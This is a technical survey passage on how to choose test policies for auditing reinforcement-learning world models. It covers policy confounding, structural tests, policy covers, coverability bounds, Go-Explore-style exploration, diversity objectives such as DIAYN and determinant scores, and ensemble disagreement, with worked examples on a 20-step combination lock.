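One experiment tested adversarial value functions in a four-room maze with a reward in one corner. One network learned 16 features by predicting 1,000 adversarial value functions. A second predicted the values of 1,000 random deterministic policies, and a third predicted only the value function of the uniformly random policy. The first network's features reflected the rooms and the paths between them, while the third's captured little beyond distance to the goal. The second network's features were even worse, because nearly all random deterministic policies keep the agent away from the goal and have values close to zero almost everywhere. Any representation can fit such a function, so an auditor would also learn very little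 from testing a thousand of these policies.

Agents then trained to reach the goal using each set of features, with 20 random seeds. Training failed with features from the single value function, even when the network had more of them. Features from adversarial value functions did about as well as proto-value functions, an older type of feature derived from how a random walk spreads through the maze.

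This is indirect evidence for auditing, because the experiment tested the policies as training targets, not on whether they could expose a flawed representation. It also relied on a complete table of the maze's transitions. Later work looked for training targets that are easier to compute. Sun and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Dabney and colleagues that fits the values of the policies a learner has already passed through. Sun and colleagues instead train the code to predict rewards and next codes, which avoids solving for a set of policies.

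### Habits that hide a missing variable

A representation that once kept the right information can lose it as training goes on. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call the cause policy confounding, in which an agent's own routine creates correlations that its representation comes to rely on.

The main example is a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. A trained agent takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other. Once it has left the start, its location reveals the signal, so the representation can drop the signal and still predict every reward correctly. But if something pushes the agent onto the other path, it arrives at the wrong goal, and a predictor that uses only location predicts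 a reward of 1 when the true reward is −1.

The formal definition compares what the code predicts along the policy's own trajectories with what happens when someone sets the code's variables from outside. A representation $\Phi$ is confounded by a policy $\pi$ if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next code. The $do$ covers every state that shares the code, including those that the policy never visits. Suau and colleagues prove that if a policy allows a code to predict rewards and next codes with fewer variables than it would need in general, the code is confounded.

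The code can also depend on a variable it should ignore. In a deterministic maze with a fixed route, the agent can work out its position from a clock alone. An auditor who only checks whether the necessary variables are present would miss the dependence on the clock.

They also prove that if one policy takes only actions that a second policy sometimes takes, a code for the first policy never needs variables beyond those required for the second. A policy that gives every action some probability is therefore the most demanding test in principle, but in an audit of limited length it may never take the unlikely ones.

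The experiments show how much deviation it takes. Suau and colleagues used three small grid worlds and 10 random seeds, and compared PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its latest policy's data, with DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience. They tested the agents in altered versions of each world:

- In the signal maze, a patch of ice pushed the agent from one path to the other.
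- In a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, the agent started near the door without the key.
- In a two-row maze, a diversion sign forced the agent onto the row that it normally never used. Here the agent could see the full state, so the problem isn't limited to environments that require memory.

In all three, PPO's return in the altered version first rose and then fell as the agent settled into a routine, while its return in the original stayed high. DQN performed optimally in both versions when it stored 100,000 experiences. With only 10,000, its performance on the ice also declined, because recent and very similar trajectories filled the store. Keeping 10% random actions at the end of training fixed the decline in the signal maze, as did replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones. Random noise wasn't enough in the corridor, presumably because an agent that makes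 occasional random moves still picks up the key and so almost never stands near the door without it.

To check that the representation was responsible, they changed the green signal to purple in the agent's input histories and measured how much PPO's action probabilities moved. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong effect in the cell where the agent chooses its goal. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The same swap would work on a world model. If changing the signal in the history doesn't change the predicted reward at the goal, the model has lost the information the signal carried.

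Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings, but they interpret several earlier results as cases of it, such as agents memorising action sequences in deterministic Atari games, or choosing actions by looking at background clouds or a game timer. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same phenomenon, lists five studies with evidence of it, two from 2024.

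### Tests that restart from the middle of a history

With both the ice and the changed starting point, someone interrupts the usual course of events and then lets a policy carry on. In *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*, Zhou (2026) turns this into a general test for world models that have to retain information about things they can no longer observe.

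A structural test consists of a probe, a continuation policy and an outcome to record. The tester takes a recorded history and samples hidden states that are consistent with it. From each sample the tester restarts a simulator and applies the probe, for example by moving the agent to a particular corner. The continuation policy then acts for a few steps. Repeating this gives a distribution of outcomes $P_\tau^h$ for history $h$ under test $\tau$, and a weighted sum of differences gives a distance between two histories:

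$$d_{\mathcal{T}}(h,h')=\sum_{\tau}w_\tau\,\Delta_\tau\big(P_\tau^h,P_\tau^{h'}\big).$$

Here $\Delta_\tau$ measures the difference between two outcome distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_\tau$ sum to 1. A good code should distinguish two histories that are a large distance apart.

Ordinary prediction error can stay low despite this kind of loss. In a grid world with a hidden goal, Zhou trained a model only to predict, and its mean squared error on observations stayed below 0.01 over 20 imagined steps. Over the same steps, a simple decoder's accuracy at reading the goal from the code fell from 95% to 42%. The planner's error in its final choice rose from 0.05 to 0.55.

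Each of the six simulated tasks has a family of 100 tests, each with a weight of 0.01. For the grid world, Zhou combined six probe settings (including one that changes nothing) with five continuations, three of them random walks, and then added 70 random-walk variants. By that count, 88 of the 100 tests use random walks, so weighting every test equally has the unintended effect of giving random walks 88% of the total weight.

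Suppose that 20 of 100 tests separate two histories completely and the other 80 do not separate them at all. The average distance is 0.20. If someone adds variants of the uninformative tests until there are 160 of them, the distance falls to 0.11. Near-duplicate policies can lower the mean value error in the same way. An auditor can avoid this by giving each family of tests a fixed total weight and dividing it among the variants.

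Zhou checked how much the weighting mattered in the grid world, using models that learned to place histories at distances that matched the tests. The success rates below are for planning with these models, over 10 training seeds.

| Test family used in training | Familiar goals | Held-out goal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per test | 87.4% | 79.8% |
| Equal total weight per family | 86.6% | 78.7% |
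| Goal-revealing probe removed | 71.4% | 41.2% |

Reweighting the test families made almost no difference, but removing the one critical test nearly halved success on the held-out goal. These results come from using the tests as training targets, and an audit score that averages over the tests could be more sensitive to the weights.

Even the full family misses some distinctions. In the three tasks where Zhou measured this, 1.1% to 1.5% of the history pairs with a distance below 0.1 had optimal action values that differed by more than 0.2.

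Some audits use a decoder to see what a code contains, such as a probe for the board position in a game. Zhou trained a second model with the same target distances, but had a separate decoder compute them from the codes. The decoder ranked pairs of grid-world histories accurately, with a correlation of 0.91, yet planning with this model succeeded on only 51.4% of held-out-goal episodes, against 79.8% when distances between the codes themselves matched the targets. So a decoder can recover information that a planner may not use well. Measuring distances between codes can also mislead an audit, because stretching the codes along one axis changes the distances but leaves every plan the same if the rest of the model is adjusted to match.

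Estimating the outcomes of structural tests for 10,000 histories, with 100 tests per history and 100 runs per test, took about 500 million simulator steps per task. Training the code to predict the hidden variables directly avoided those steps, but planning success under changed conditions was 6.4 percentage points lower than with structural tests, averaged over the six tasks. Both methods need privileged access to the simulator during training. On a physical robot, an auditor can't restart from a sampled hidden state and has to find a policy that reaches it.

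## Policies built to reach every state

A random policy almost never reaches some states. For example, a lock might open only after 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, and jam for the rest of the episode after one wrong choice. A random policy opens this lock in about one of every $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) episodes, while a policy that plays the correct sequence opens it every time.

Suppose a world model of this lock is correct except that it predicts the lock stays shut after the last correct choice. An auditor who runs the random policy for 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of seeing the lock open, so the model will almost certainly pass. The same audit would catch an error near the start, because the random policy gets through the first five choices about 300 times. It gets through the first ten only about ten times.

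### Policy covers

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, define the maximum reaching probability of a state as the highest probability with which any policy reaches it:

$$\mu(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(s).$$

A set of policies is an $\epsilon$-policy cover if, for every state $s$, it contains a policy $\pi$ with

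$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(s)\ge\mu(s)-\epsilon.$$

The definition compares each policy with the best achievable one because often no policy can reach a state with certainty. If every correct choice still jams the lock 10% of the time, no policy can open it in more than $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of episodes. A cover then needs a policy that opens it in close to 12% of episodes. Every policy satisfies the condition for any state whose maximum reaching probability is below $\epsilon$, so an auditor has to set $\epsilon$ well below that maximum for the rarest state that matters.

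In the original lock, two policies are enough to form a cover. One plays the correct sequence and passes through every unjammed position, and the other starts with a wrong choice and passes through every jammed one. But reaching a state doesn't test every action there. To try both actions at each unjammed position, the auditor needs the correct sequence and 20 others, each making its first wrong choice at a different one of the 20 steps. Together these 21 sequences reach every state, as the result of Grimm and colleagues requires.

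### Building a cover layer by layer

An auditor can find the correct sequence in far fewer than a million episodes by building it one step at a time. Suppose a light shows whether the lock has jammed. The auditor first tries each action once and keeps one policy that jams the lock and one that leaves it unjammed. At each later step, the auditor extends both policies by each of the two actions, which takes four episodes, and again keeps one policy per state. Twenty steps take $2+19\times4=78$ episodes, because the work grows with the number of states, which is two at each step, rather than with the number of action sequences, which is over a million.

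Du and colleagues extend this procedure to observations such as images, where the auditor can't simply read off the state. They assume that one state may produce many different observations but that no observation can come from two states. Each layer then takes four steps:

1. Run a policy drawn at random from the previous layer's cover, then take a random action. Repeat many times.
2. Train a regression to predict, from the new observation, which earlier state and action led to it. The ideal answer is a list of probabilities, and it is the same for all observations of one state.
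3. Group observations with similar answers into clusters, and treat each cluster as a state.
4. Estimate how often each action leads from one cluster to another, and compute the policy most likely to reach each new cluster.

With enough data, this gives a cover with at most one policy per state in each layer. The required number of episodes grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, and also grows as the hardest state to reach becomes rarer. It doesn't depend directly on how many different images the states can produce.

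The experiments used locks with three states per layer and four actions, two of which are safe at each step. For 20 steps, the odds of random success are again one in 1,048,576. Q-learning with occasional random actions couldn't solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 episodes, even though it had access to the hidden states. The layered method received only noisy observations, and on locks that met its assumptions, the number of episodes it needed grew nearly in proportion to the lock's length. It needed roughly five times as many episodes as a near-optimal algorithm that had access to the hidden states. For one 20-step lock, the best setting collected 300 episodes per layer, or about 6,000 in total. Performance declined when noise made the observations of different states overlap. Later theory, including the 2024 work on coverability below, removes the requirement that every state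 be reasonably easy to reach.

### The price of covering for any reward

An auditor often doesn't know which rewards a model will have to predict. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies the corresponding learning problem. An agent first explores without any reward. It then receives any number of rewards and has to find a nearly optimal policy for each one from the data it already has.

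The algorithm defines a reward for every state and step, equal to 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary learning algorithm learns to reach the state by maximising this reward. The method keeps all the policies from that training, changes each one to choose its action at random when it reaches the state, and pools them. It then runs policies from the pool and counts the transitions.

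For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the pool visits each state-action pair at least $1/(2SAH)$ times as often as any policy could, except in states that are very hard to reach. Jin and colleagues prove that a model estimated from enough of the pool's data predicts every policy's value to within $\epsilon$ under any rewards between 0 and 1. An auditor could therefore collect the data once and use the estimated model as a reference. Comparing the audited model with it would reveal value errors larger than $\epsilon$ for policies that nobody has run.

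The number of episodes needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$\underbrace{\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{one known reward}}\qquad\text{against at least}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{any reward}}.$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, these expressions come to 16 million and 1.6 billion. The figure for covering any reward is larger by a factor of 100, the number of states. The upper bound for their algorithm depends on $S$, $A$ and $\epsilon$ in the same way but grows with $H^5$.

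The extra factor comes from how much the auditor has to learn about each action. In the hard case used in the proof, an action can lead to any of many states with nearly equal probability. For one known reward, the auditor needs only the average reward over those states, which is a single number, but for arbitrary rewards the auditor needs the whole distribution, which has about as many numbers as there are states. This is also why Grimm and colleagues needed as many independent functions as states to identify the true model.

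A decision contract that lists a few rewards might avoid this requirement. The lower bound assumes an unlimited number of rewards, and Jin and colleagues leave open whether it still holds for a small set fixed in advance.

The guarantee also excludes any state that no policy reaches at a given step with probability above $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$, which is about one in 800,000 in the example. Together these states can change a policy's value by at most $\epsilon/2$, because no step earns more than 1. Excluding them is reasonable for average performance but risky for rare accidents. If the penalty for an accident is 10,000 times the reward for a normal step, the auditor has to rescale the rewards to fit the accident within the range. To keep the same accuracy for ordinary steps, $\epsilon$ must then be 10,000 times smaller, which raises the number of episodes by a factor of 100 million.

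### Coverage in large state spaces

One policy per state is impossible when the states are camera images that almost never repeat. Theorists instead measure how widely the available policies can spread out. Write $d_\pi(x,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $x$ and takes action $a$ at a given step. The coverability of a set of policies is

$$C=\inf_{\mu}\;\sup_{\pi,x,a}\frac{d_\pi(x,a)}{\mu(x,a)}=\sum_{x,a}\sup_{\pi}d_\pi(x,a),$$

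where $\mu$ here is a distribution of data over states and actions. The first expression takes the best possible data distribution and asks how much more often a policy could visit some pair than the data does. The second adds up the greatest probability of reaching each pair. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the two are equal.

At any step of the lock after the first, there are two states and two actions, and for each of the four state-action pairs, some policy reaches it with certainty. Coverability is therefore 4. If each state instead appears as one of a million equally likely images, there are two million images, but no policy can reach a particular one with probability above one in a million, so the sum is still 4. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) states this invariance as a general lemma for the version of coverability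 that counts states alone. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this version differs from the one above by at most a factor of the number of actions.

Coverability describes the environment. To choose the test policies themselves, an auditor needs a score for a particular set. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose the $L_1$-coverage objective. Let $p$ be a mixture of policies, one of which the auditor draws at random for each episode, and let $d_p$ be the mixture's average occupancy at the given step. The objective is

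$$\Psi_\varepsilon(p)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim d_\pi}\left[\frac{d_\pi(x,a)}{d_p(x,a)+\varepsilon\,d_\pi(x,a)}\right],$$

and lower is better. It finds the policy that the mixture covers worst, averaged over the places that policy visits. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the score from exceeding $1/\varepsilon$, so places that the mixture almost never visits can't make it infinite.

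With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and only states counted, the random policy scores about 999 at the end of the lock sequence. This is close to the maximum of 1,000 because the policy almost never reaches the open state. An equal mixture of the correct sequence and a jamming policy scores about 2.

A low score lets an auditor transfer a measurement from the test policies to other policies. Let $g(x,a)$ be the model's one-step error, between 0 and $B$. Amortila and colleagues prove that for every policy in $\Pi$,

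$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\le 2\sqrt{\Psi_\varepsilon(p)\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[g^2]}+\Psi_\varepsilon(p)\,\varepsilon B.$$

If $B=1$ and the mean squared error on the test policies is 0.0001, the average error under any policy at that step is at most about 0.03 with the equal mixture and about 1.6 with the random policy. The second bound is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. Both bounds apply only to averages, so the error could still be large in a state that a policy visits once in a thousand episodes. A stricter objective would compare the mixture with each policy at every state separately, but Amortila and colleagues construct an environment with coverability of at most 2 in which every mixture gets the worst possible score on that objective.

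Minimising $\Psi_\varepsilon$ directly is difficult because $d_\pi$ enters it twice. Amortila and colleagues replace it with a series of ordinary reward-maximisation problems. In round $t$, they train a policy on the reward

$$r_t(x,a)=\frac{\mu(x,a)}{\sum_{i<t}d_{\pi_i}(x,a)+C_\mu\,\mu(x,a)},$$

where $\mu$ is a reference distribution, such as the uniform one, and $C_\mu$ is the largest ratio between any policy's occupancy and $\mu$. The reward for a pair falls as earlier policies visit it more. At the end of the lock, both states start with a reward of 0.5. If the first policy jams the lock, the reward for the jammed state falls to 0.25, and the next policy does better by opening it. After $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, an equal mixture of all the policies has a score of at most $6C_\mu\log(2/\varepsilon)$. An alternative reward uses the environment's transition probabilities in place of $\mu$,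 with a looser bound.

They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to build up momentum to leave a valley. Over 10 runs, their policies reached about twice as many distinct states as either uniformly random actions or a method that maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the visited states are spread. Only their policies explored both hills. The entropy method produced a more even spread but reached fewer states, so an auditor who reported entropy alone would have preferred the worse set. The experiment was a small proof of concept in which the environment was known in advance.

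### Returning to old states before exploring

Larger experiments use methods that keep an archive of visited states. The best known is Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019. It divides states into cells, for example by position on the screen, and stores the best trajectory found so far to each cell. It then repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it, explores from there for a fixed number of steps, and adds any new cells to the archive. In the lock, an agent that has returned to position 12 needs only one correct guess to reach position 13.

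In a deterministic simulator, Go-Explore's stored trajectories form a policy cover of the cells reached so far, since replaying the same actions always leads to the same place. When outcomes are random, replaying may fail, so a second phase uses the trajectories to train a more robust policy. Go-Explore exceeded human performance on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, two Atari games with rare rewards where earlier methods had struggled.

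The rule for choosing a cell matters greatly. Go-Explore favours cells it has rarely chosen or visited, and those with unvisited neighbours. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares alternatives, including uniform random choice, rules specific to one game, and language models that pick promising states from the archive.

Savinov and colleagues (2018) measured novelty by the number of steps needed to reach a state. They trained a network to judge whether an agent could get from one observation to another within a few steps, and gave a bonus only for observations that were further away than that from everything in memory. Television static should earn little under this rule, because the next pattern is always one step away. Hu and colleagues (2023) used a learned world model to choose goals. Their agent simulated travelling to each candidate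 goal, estimated how much it could still discover from where it would end up, and set off for the goal with the highest estimate.

*SENSEI* (2025) combines both stages in one reward. The agent mostly looks for states with high interestingness scores. Once it finds one, the reward gives more weight to exploring where an ensemble of models makes differing predictions.

*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) presents a successor to Go-Explore and compares the two directly. In Go-Explore, a large archive leaves each cell with only a small chance of selection. If a room has a single door and the archive contains 10,000 cells, Go-Explore rarely starts near that door. TopoExplore looks for holes, which are unvisited regions completely surrounded by visited cells. It gives extra selection weight to the cells around each hole, with more for larger holes, and reduces a cell's share of this weight after each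 attempt to enter the hole from it. After a fixed number of attempts from every surrounding cell, it marks the hole as sealed.

| Test | Go-Explore | TopoExplore |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out 2D worlds where it found the goal, out of 189 | 152 | 167 |
| Median steps to the goal, where both found it | 186,000 | 126,000 |
| Runs that entered all six chambers, out of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Runs that entered all eight chambers, out of 5 | 2 | 5 |

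In the worlds where both methods found the goal, TopoExplore was faster in 97 but slower in 54. On Montezuma's Revenge, it entered a surrounded room sooner in five of six paired runs, but such rooms are rare in that game and the score didn't change. Carlson also created the benchmark, whose worlds have the kind of structure the method searches for, so independent tests would be valuable.

For an audit, the record of holes may be as useful as the speed. It lists the surrounded regions and the attempts made to enter each, so the auditor can see where the test policies failed to go. A count of visited cells doesn't show whether anything is missing.

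### Coverage measured by the system under audit

All these methods need a way to decide which states exist and whether a policy has reached them. If the auditor uses the audited model or its representation for this, the errors under investigation can keep the auditor from seeing evidence of them.

Suppose a model of the lock wrongly predicts that the correct choice at step 12 jams it. No policy can then reach any later unjammed position in the model, so a planner that uses the model to build a cover makes no policy for those positions. The auditor's calculation still shows full coverage.

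Running the policies in the real environment can correct this if the auditor tries every action in each state the model predicts to be reachable. Any real route out of those states must leave them through a transition that the model rules out. In the lock, running the policy for step 12 and then making the correct choice leaves the lock unjammed, which contradicts the model. If outcomes are random, the revealing transition may be rare, so the auditor may need many repetitions.

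Amortila and colleagues turn this into a loop. Their algorithm fits a model to the real data collected so far, computes a cover inside that model, runs a policy from the cover in the real environment, and refits the model. They prove that in each round the cover either works well in the real environment or produces data that exposes an error in the fitted model. An auditor using this loop would keep the fitted model separate from the audited one, which has to stay fixed during the audit.

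The guarantee holds only if the class of models the algorithm can fit includes the true environment. If every model in the class lacks some variable, refitting can't add it. The proven number of episodes also grows with $H^8$, which is about 26 billion when $H$ is 20 steps, so it can't serve as a practical budget. The Mountain Car experiment used a known environment, so it provides no evidence of how well the loop works.

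A similar problem arises when the audited representation produces the same code whether or not the lock has jammed. Each step then has only one code, so any sequence of actions reaches every code. A single episode achieves 100% coverage of the codes, but the chance that it opened the lock is one in 1,048,576. Rollouts in the real environment don't help if the auditor records only the codes.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who varied the number of clusters in their layered method. It failed with too few clusters because it couldn't identify all the states, but it still worked well with too many. So an auditor who is unsure how finely to divide states is safer using too many clusters than too few, although extra clusters can't recover a variable that the code has lost.

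A representation built for exploration can merge states that the agent needs to tell apart. For example, pressing a button might turn a light red or green at random, after which the agent must choose the door of the same colour. Both colours follow the same state and action, so the regression of Du and colleagues gives the same output for both, and the method merges them. A policy that acts on the merged state opens the right door half the time, while a policy that saw the colour could always succeed. The paper's proof excludes such cases by assuming that different states have sufficiently different histories, which is always true in deterministic environments.

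When the system runs in a simulator, the auditor can count the simulator's own state variables instead of relying on the audited code. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore treats the same position with a different number of keys as a different cell. Including keys in the state would also separate the two situations that Suau and colleagues' agents confused in the corridor with a key and a door. The auditor still has to decide which variables to count, because including every one, down to each pixel of television static, produces endless new states that don't matter.

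On a physical robot, the auditor can measure coverage with a separate encoder or a separate sensor. A second encoder trained with the same objective on the same data may well merge the same states. An encoder trained with a different objective is a better check, because the objective affects what information the encoder keeps, as in Rakelly and colleagues' gripper game. Carlson gives an example of the sensor approach in simulated homes, where an explorer built its map from depth measurements alone. It also walked to every target it selected, as a physical robot would have to, instead of restoring saved states.

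## Experiments with policies trained to behave differently from one another

A policy cover requires a list of states, which auditors who work with camera images or a physical robot seldom have. They can instead train a modest number of policies under a diversity objective, which rewards the policies for behaving differently from one another. Whether these policies expose more of the model's errors depends largely on how the objective defines "different", because two policies can differ greatly by one definition and still lead to the same situations.

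### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2019), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues train one network to act out many policies, which they call skills. At the start of each episode the network receives a label $z$, and a classifier $q(z\mid s)$ estimates from each visited state which label it was. The method, known as DIAYN, gives the agent the reward

$$r_z(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z),$$

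where $p(z)$ is the share of episodes with that label. The reward is zero if the classifier can only guess. With 50 equally common skills and perfect classification, it is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, at every step. On average, it is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and labels:

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=H(S)-H(S\mid Z).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(Z\mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the label once the state is known. DIAYN adds a bonus for random actions, so that each skill visits as wide a range of states as it can while its label can still be inferred from them.

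Suppose two skills are trained on the 20-step lock, which jams after one wrong choice, and the classifier sees the step number and whether the lock has jammed. If one skill jams the lock at once, the other earns $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for each step it keeps the lock from jamming. This reward leads it along the correct sequence one choice at a time.

Now suppose the classifier also sees which hand the agent uses. Both skills can jam the lock on the first step, one with the left hand and one with the right, and collect a reward of 0.69 at every step. That is the maximum, so opening the lock would not increase it.

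### Policies that mutual information leaves out

Even with a sensible choice of variables, mutual information doesn't produce every policy that an auditor might want. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, work out what such training gives at its best. Write $d_z$ for the occupancy of skill $z$, scaled to sum to 1 over the states, and $\bar d$ for the average over all skills. Then

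$$I(S;Z)=\sum_z p(z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_z\,\|\,\bar d),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. At the maximum, every skill in use is equally far from the average by this measure, and no other policy is further away. Policies closer to the average drop out, even if one of them is the best policy for some reward. There is also always a solution with no more skills than states.

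For example, suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, which lead to three places with the probabilities below. The last column gives each policy's divergence from the average of the first two policies.

| Policy | Left room | Right room | Cellar | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Always action 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

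Mutual information is highest, at 0.55, when the first two policies are each chosen half the time. Choosing all three equally often lowers it to 0.45. But action 3 reaches the cellar three times as often as either other action, so the two skills are far from a good policy cover. The audit also can't detect any error in the model's prediction for action 3, because neither skill takes that action.

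The skills' average state distribution is a more useful result of this training than the individual skills. It has the smallest worst-case divergence from any policy's occupancy of all distributions over states. A mixture of the skills is therefore a reasonable way to visit states, as long as the auditor also tries other actions in those states.

### Entropy, determinants and archives

Maximum state entropy does without labels and rewards an even spread of visits:

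$$H(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s).$$

In practice, a policy can be trained with a reward of $-\log d(s)$ in each state, which is large where earlier policies rarely went. A single policy that visits every state can have high entropy, but its mutual information is zero because there is only one label to guess. Entropy also counts every distinguishable state equally. Watching a television with 1,000 equally likely patterns of static gives an entropy of 6.9 nats, while opening the lock in half of all episodes adds at most 0.69.

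Neither measure says directly whether a set contains near-copies. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, score the whole set at once. They describe each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states, written $\phi(\pi)$, and convert the distance between two descriptions into a similarity between 0 and 1. The score is the determinant of the matrix of similarities:

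$$\mathrm{Div}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=k\big(\phi(\pi_i),\phi(\pi_j)\big).$$

For two policies with similarity $k$, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and $k$ elsewhere, so its determinant is $1-k^2$.

| Set of policies | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Two, similarity 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Two, similarity 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Three, every similarity 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Three, one pair at 0.9 and the other pairs at 0.1 | 0.19 |
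| Any set with a duplicate | 0 |

The average distance between policies doesn't penalise duplicates as the determinant does. For example, four policies on a line from 0 to 1 have a mean pairwise distance of 0.67 when two sit at each end and 0.56 when they are evenly spaced, although half of the first set is redundant. The determinant is 0 for the first set and positive for the second.

An auditor should compare determinants only between sets of the same size, because adding a policy can never raise the score. In the table, it drops from 0.99 to 0.97. A set of 20 policies scores 0 if all of them are identical, but also if 19 are very different and the other is a copy of one of them. The score also depends on the similarity function. A common choice is $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2\ell^2)$, where the user sets the length scale $\ell$. Two policies one unit apart then score 0.99 if $\ell$ is 0.47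 and 0.19 if it is 2.18.

Quality-diversity methods keep an archive of policies. The best known is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015). The user chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their range into cells. The algorithm picks a policy from the archive, changes it slightly, runs it, and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. It stores the new policy there if the cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower performance score. The archive therefore holds whole policies that behave differently, rather than routes to different states as in Go-Explore.

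For Push-T, the block-pushing task, the features might be the block's final position on a 10 by 10 grid and its orientation in eight directions. That gives 800 cells, and adding the arm's position on the same grid gives 80,000. An empty cell marks behaviour that the test policy set doesn't cover, though it may be behaviour that no policy can produce.

### The measure of behaviour

All of these objectives require someone to decide which features of behaviour count. Suppose the similarity of two policies on the lock is the share of choices on which they match. The correct sequence and one that goes wrong only at the last step match on 19 of 20 choices, so their determinant is about 0.10, although only one of them opens the lock. Two policies that make the same wrong first choice and then opposite choices match on 1 of 20, so their determinant is 0.998, although the lock stays jammed for the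 whole episode under both. Maximising the determinant would favour the second pair, which can't reveal a mistake about the open lock.

Something similar may have happened in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, where Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) used diversity objectives to collect training data. They added 500 episodes from DIAYN with 50 skills to about 3,000 episodes of Push-T from an expert policy. DIAYN's classifier received only the block's position and orientation. They trained a video world model on the combined data and measured its recall, the share of an object's pixels it rendered correctly, over 33 predicted steps. The test episodes came from a policy trained to imitate the expert.

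| Training data | Recall for the arm's tip | Recall for the block |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 | 0.322 |
| With 500 from DIAYN | 0.233 | 0.364 |
| With 500 from ICM | 0.222 | 0.393 |
| With 500 recovery episodes | 0.272 | 0.378 |

ICM, a curiosity method that rewards prediction errors, was also applied only to the block here. Both methods raised recall for the block and lowered it for the arm. The recovery episodes, which alternated between a random walk and the expert, raised recall for the block without lowering it for the arm. None of the three additions clearly raised joint recall, the lower of the two scores at each step, under any of three test policies.

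The choice of variables can't be the whole explanation. METRA, a newer method from 2024, rewards skills for reaching states that are many steps apart, which excludes differences that take only a few steps to produce, such as the choice of hand. When Bateman and colleagues applied it to the arm as well as the block, recall for the arm still didn't improve consistently. They suggest that the new episodes were too far from the expert's for the model to connect the two. They also trained only one model per dataset, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance in training.

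### Disagreement between models

An auditor can also look for places where several learned models make different predictions, instead of comparing behaviour. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which trains a small ensemble of models on the same data with different initial weights. It then trains a policy inside a world model, rewarding it for reaching states and actions where the ensemble's predictions vary most. With enough data on a region, the predictions converge and the reward there fades, so the policy moves on. The reward fades even for television static, because every model in the ensemble learns to predict the same average picture, whereas a reward for prediction error would keep the policy in front of the screen.

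For predictions $f_1,\dots,f_K$ with average $\bar f$ and a true value $y$, a simple identity relates disagreement to error:

$$\frac1K\sum_k(f_k-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac1K\sum_k(f_k-\bar f)^2.$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which Plan2Explore uses as the reward, up to a constant factor. So when members disagree, some of them must be wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong prediction.

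| Three predictions, true value 1 | Average squared error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 |

The policy would go to the first place and ignore the second, where the error is ten times larger. Ensemble members are likely to share such errors when they all learn from the same recordings. If no recording shows the lock being opened, every member may predict that it stays shut. In Plan2Explore the members also receive their input from a shared encoder, so they all miss any distinction that the encoder has lost.

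An auditor can reduce this risk by adding models with a separate encoder and different training data. Rewarding the policy for the model's measured error would remove the blind spot, but computing that reward requires observing the real outcome.

### Indirect evidence from training data

Three of the four recent experiments discussed here mainly vary the policies that collect training data. They inform the choice of test policies only indirectly, by showing where models trained on narrow data fail.

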